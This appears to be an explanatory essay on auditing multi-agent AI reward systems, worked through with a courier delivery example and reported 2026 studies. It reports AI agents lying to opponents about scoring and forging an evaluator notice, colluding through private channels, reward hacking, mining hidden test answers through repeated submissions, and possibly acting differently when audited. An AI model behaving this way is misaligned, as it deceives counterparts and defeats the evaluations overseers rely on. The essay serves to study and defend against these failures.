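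A language-model agent can be optimised through its prompt instead of its weights. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, repeatedly rewrote one agent's prompt and kept the versions that earned the most against a fixed opponent. In one game, two agents bargain over 100 units. A deal costs each of them 30, leaving 40 units of profit to share, and both get zero if they don't agree. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the optimised agent's average profit rose from 20.5 to 65, so its opponent accepted an average loss of 25 when it could have walked away with zero.

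Against GPT-5.2, the optimised agent's average profit rose from 20.25 to only 39.10, about what it would earn by taking the whole 40 in every game. GPT-5.2 averaged −13.10. These averages imply that the agents reached a deal in about 13 of 20 games and that GPT-5.2 lost about 20 units in each deal. The profit alone doesn't show these losses, so an auditor should record what the deviation does to everyone as well as what it earns.

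In society A, every courier records 10 deliveries. A courier that stops going to the far districts records 12, so A is not an equilibrium. In society B, each courier already records 12 and can't do better alone, because a swap requires another courier. The one-agent test therefore shows no possible gain in B, even though two districts get no service.

Agents can also do well on this test by uniting against any deviator. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that this can make them seem hard to exploit even if they play badly otherwise. Price-fixing sellers who punish undercutting would pass for the same reason.

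### Letting a group deviate

In society B, two couriers who swap parcels all day each record 16 deliveries instead of 12. If all ten couriers do this, the society records 160 deliveries and no customer receives anything. Society C has a mild version of the same problem.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, define a measure that covers single agents and groups. It is the largest average gain per member that any group can get by changing its behaviour together:

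max over S and a′ of (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} [U_i(a′, others) − U_i(a)].

Here S is the group, |S| is its size, a is the current behaviour of all the agents, a′ is the group's new behaviour and U_i is the reward of member i. For society B, the value is 0 if S can contain only one courier and 4 if it can contain two.

An auditor can't require this number to be zero. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Liu and colleagues use, two players each get 0.6 if they both cooperate and 0.2 if they both defect. A player that defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Either player can gain 0.4 by defecting from joint cooperation, and each gains 0.4 if they switch together from joint defection to cooperation. Every outcome leaves one player, or both together, able to gain by switching, so Liu and colleagues look for behaviour that makes the largest gain as small as possible. In this game, a coin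 toss that tells one player to cooperate and the other to defect reduces the largest gain to 0.1. But this most stable arrangement gives the players a total of 1, less than the 1.2 they get when both cooperate.

Some deviations also help the society. When all the agents in the pot game rest, a group that starts working together benefits both itself and the society. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) separates helpful deviations from harmful ones by checking whether a welfare measure rises or falls when an agent deviates. A deviation is evidence of a gap only if it benefits the deviators and lowers welfare.

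Ten couriers can form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the auditor has to choose which to test. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance. In its simulated hospitals, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than groups of department agents.

Nakamura and colleagues also gave two ordinary agents in a cooperative team a private channel, without telling them to collude. They computed each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own action, and compared the pair's regret with everyone else's. The comparison shifted in the pair's favour for 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence of collusion, since about half the models would show such a shift by chance if the channel had no effect. When the researchers used a language model to assess the messages, they found a clear rise in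 collusion for only two of the 19. When they prompted the pair to maximise its joint reward, both measures rose for 15 models.

The two measures hardly agreed on which models colluded most. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then acted normally, so an auditor has to examine both messages and actions. To use the method, the auditor also needs to know which agents are in the group, and so far Nakamura and colleagues have tried it only on single-step tasks.

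### Changing the world, and asking the agents

The auditor can change a price, a travel time, the number of agents or what they can see. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much information agents received in six games. More information lowered welfare in the three games where the agents' interests conflicted, but tended to raise it or made little difference in the other three. A live map of all couriers could thus help them divide the work or find partners for swaps. The evidence comes from one set of agents, and only a test in the market would show which effect is stronger.

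To find out what the couriers think the scorer checks, the auditor can ask copies of them, so that the question doesn't alter how the originals behave. It is worth asking again after the agents have talked to each other, because they may have misled each other about the scoring. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining experiments, some of the optimised agents lied about it without being told to deceive anyone. One told its opponent that a smaller share meant a larger profit. Another, in a trading game, sent a fake notice from the evaluators claiming that quick acceptance raised the score.

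Asking agents about the scorer helps the auditor but may not make them more honest. *BAITBENCH* (2026) had agents label each of their own experiments valid, invalid or unsure, but the labeling did not consistently reduce reward hacking. The comparison had only two runs per setting.

The couriers can also see a public list of everyone's routes and recorded deliveries. After one successful swap, the others can learn from the list how to swap and that the scanner accepts it. Adding a disclaimer to the list would probably not help much. When Vaid told agents running on gpt-4.1 that a shared record was for information only, 80% still cheated, versus 86% without the notice. Removing the swap from the list seems more promising, but Vaid leaves the equivalent fix for code to future research.

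### A measure that nobody optimises

The last test needs a measure of welfare that is not used in the rewards, in training or in choosing between versions. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) treats the score its evolved team optimised as suspect and reports performance on separate tasks. In *SpecBench* (2026), strong and weak coding models both got nearly full marks on the visible tests, and only hidden tests showed which programs worked properly.

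In the delivery market, the auditor could telephone a random sample of customers in each district and ask whether their parcel came that day. The welfare measure calculated from their answers also has to pass the ranking test. The average over the ten districts would fail, because Society A delivers 75% of near orders and all far ones, while B delivers all near orders and no far ones, and both average 80%. The share delivered in the worst-served district does better, since it is 73% for A and zero for B.

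Such a measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used. In one task described in *EdgeBench* (2026), an agent received the size of its error on each hidden case and used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. In another task, an agent's best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, although its average was 484. The developers limited the number of submissions and made the feedback less detailed. A designer who tries 50 versions of a reward and keeps the one with the best telephone survey result is also optimising for the survey.

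### Repairing the market

| Fault | Link in the chain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps count as deliveries | Scorer | Count each order once, when the customer confirms it |
| Speed and coverage earn nothing | Society score | Count same-day deliveries only, and reward service to every district |
| A far trip costs a courier 2 points | Individual reward | Pay more for far trips, or use a difference reward |
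| The couriers have too few hours | World | Add three couriers, or say which orders may wait |
| The public list suggests that volume is what counts | Believed scorer | Publish the rule and the new score instead |

The first repair lowers C's score to 90. The order is now B, A, C, and σ rises from −1 to 0.33. But rerunning the error test reveals a new problem. Some customers never confirm, and couriers that learn who they are will serve them last. If the designer counts silence as confirmation, couriers can leave those parcels anywhere. The group test must now include customers, since a customer could agree to confirm a parcel that never came in return for a favour.

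For the second repair, the designer might multiply the number of same-day deliveries by the share of districts served. If all the deliveries in the example arrive the same day, this gives 100 for A, 96 for B and 72 for C, so σ is 1. A fourth sample outcome, society D, shows why that isn't enough. Its couriers make one token delivery to each far district and spend the rest of the day in the near ones.

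| Society | Same-day deliveries | Share delivered in the worst-served district | Deliveries × share of districts served | Deliveries + 100 × worst share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 73% | 100 | 173 |
| D | 116 | 20% | 116 | 136 |
| B | 120 | 0% | 96 | 120 |
| C | 90 | 0% | 72 | 90 |

Multiplication ranks D above A even though four in five far customers wait. The score in the last column puts all four in the intended order. The highest possible score is 184, from a society that makes 104 deliveries and fills 80% of the orders in every district. The weight of 100 is still a judgement that one percentage point in the worst-served district is worth one delivery. The worst-served district's share is now part of the score, so it can no longer serve as an independent measure. The auditor needs another, such as how many hours customers wait, which "same-day" doesn't measure.

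The couriers still have no reason to care, because each one's reward is its own number of deliveries. If the designer awards 3.5 points for a far delivery, that delivery earns a courier more than the three near ones it replaces, and the society settles at A. But this repair fails the parameter test. When roadworks stretch a far trip to four hours, a courier could earn 4 points from near deliveries in the same time, so it abandons the far districts again.

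A difference reward adapts better. Starting from the best society, a courier that swaps one far trip for near deliveries lowers both the society score and its own reward by 18. If trips take four hours and the other couriers' work is adjusted to match, the loss is still about 10. Starting from society B, though, a courier that makes a single far trip loses 2 points, because the other far district still has no service. It gains 16 only if it spends half its day serving both. A one-agent test that varies one trip at a time would miss this gain, and so might a courier that learns by trial and error.

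The group test then shows a worse problem: the couriers can raise their rewards together by making themselves hard to replace. In the best society, each courier's difference reward is between 25 and 30 if they share all the districts. If each courier takes one district for itself, the society score stays at 184, but every courier's reward rises to 84 or more because a whole district would go unserved without it. No courier can bring this about alone. The harm appears only when the auditor changes another parameter and takes one courier away. The designer could prevent private territories by assigning orders at random, but would then have to rerun the tests on that version.

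### What the audit cannot show

The ranking test covers only the outcomes that someone thinks of. Society D was not among the first three samples, and without it the multiplied score would have passed with a perfect σ. Optimised deviators can find outcomes that nobody imagined, but they can also miss some. An auditor can therefore report which deviations were tried, by what method and for how long, but can't rule out others.

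The audit also takes the designer's ranking as given, and reasonable people may reject it. Society B delivers 20 more parcels than A, so someone who counts customers instead of districts would rank it first. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared three standard definitions of welfare: the players' total payoff, the worst-off player's payoff and a measure named after John Nash. The three definitions picked the same best outcomes in 90% of its scenarios, and all the disagreements came from one type of game. But those scenarios have only two players and four possible outcomes, and there is much more room for disagreement with ten couriers and 130 customers. A test can only show people what they would give up with each choice.

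Finally, agents may behave differently during an audit. Nakamura and colleagues made their simulations resemble real work, partly for this reason, but did not measure whether the models recognised the test. A courier that can tell scripted partners from real ones could refuse every swap during the audit and accept them afterwards. Phoning customers after the launch helps somewhat, because their answers don't depend on how the couriers behaved in the test. But if the couriers learn when the calls take place, they can deliver promptly on those days and swap parcels on the others.
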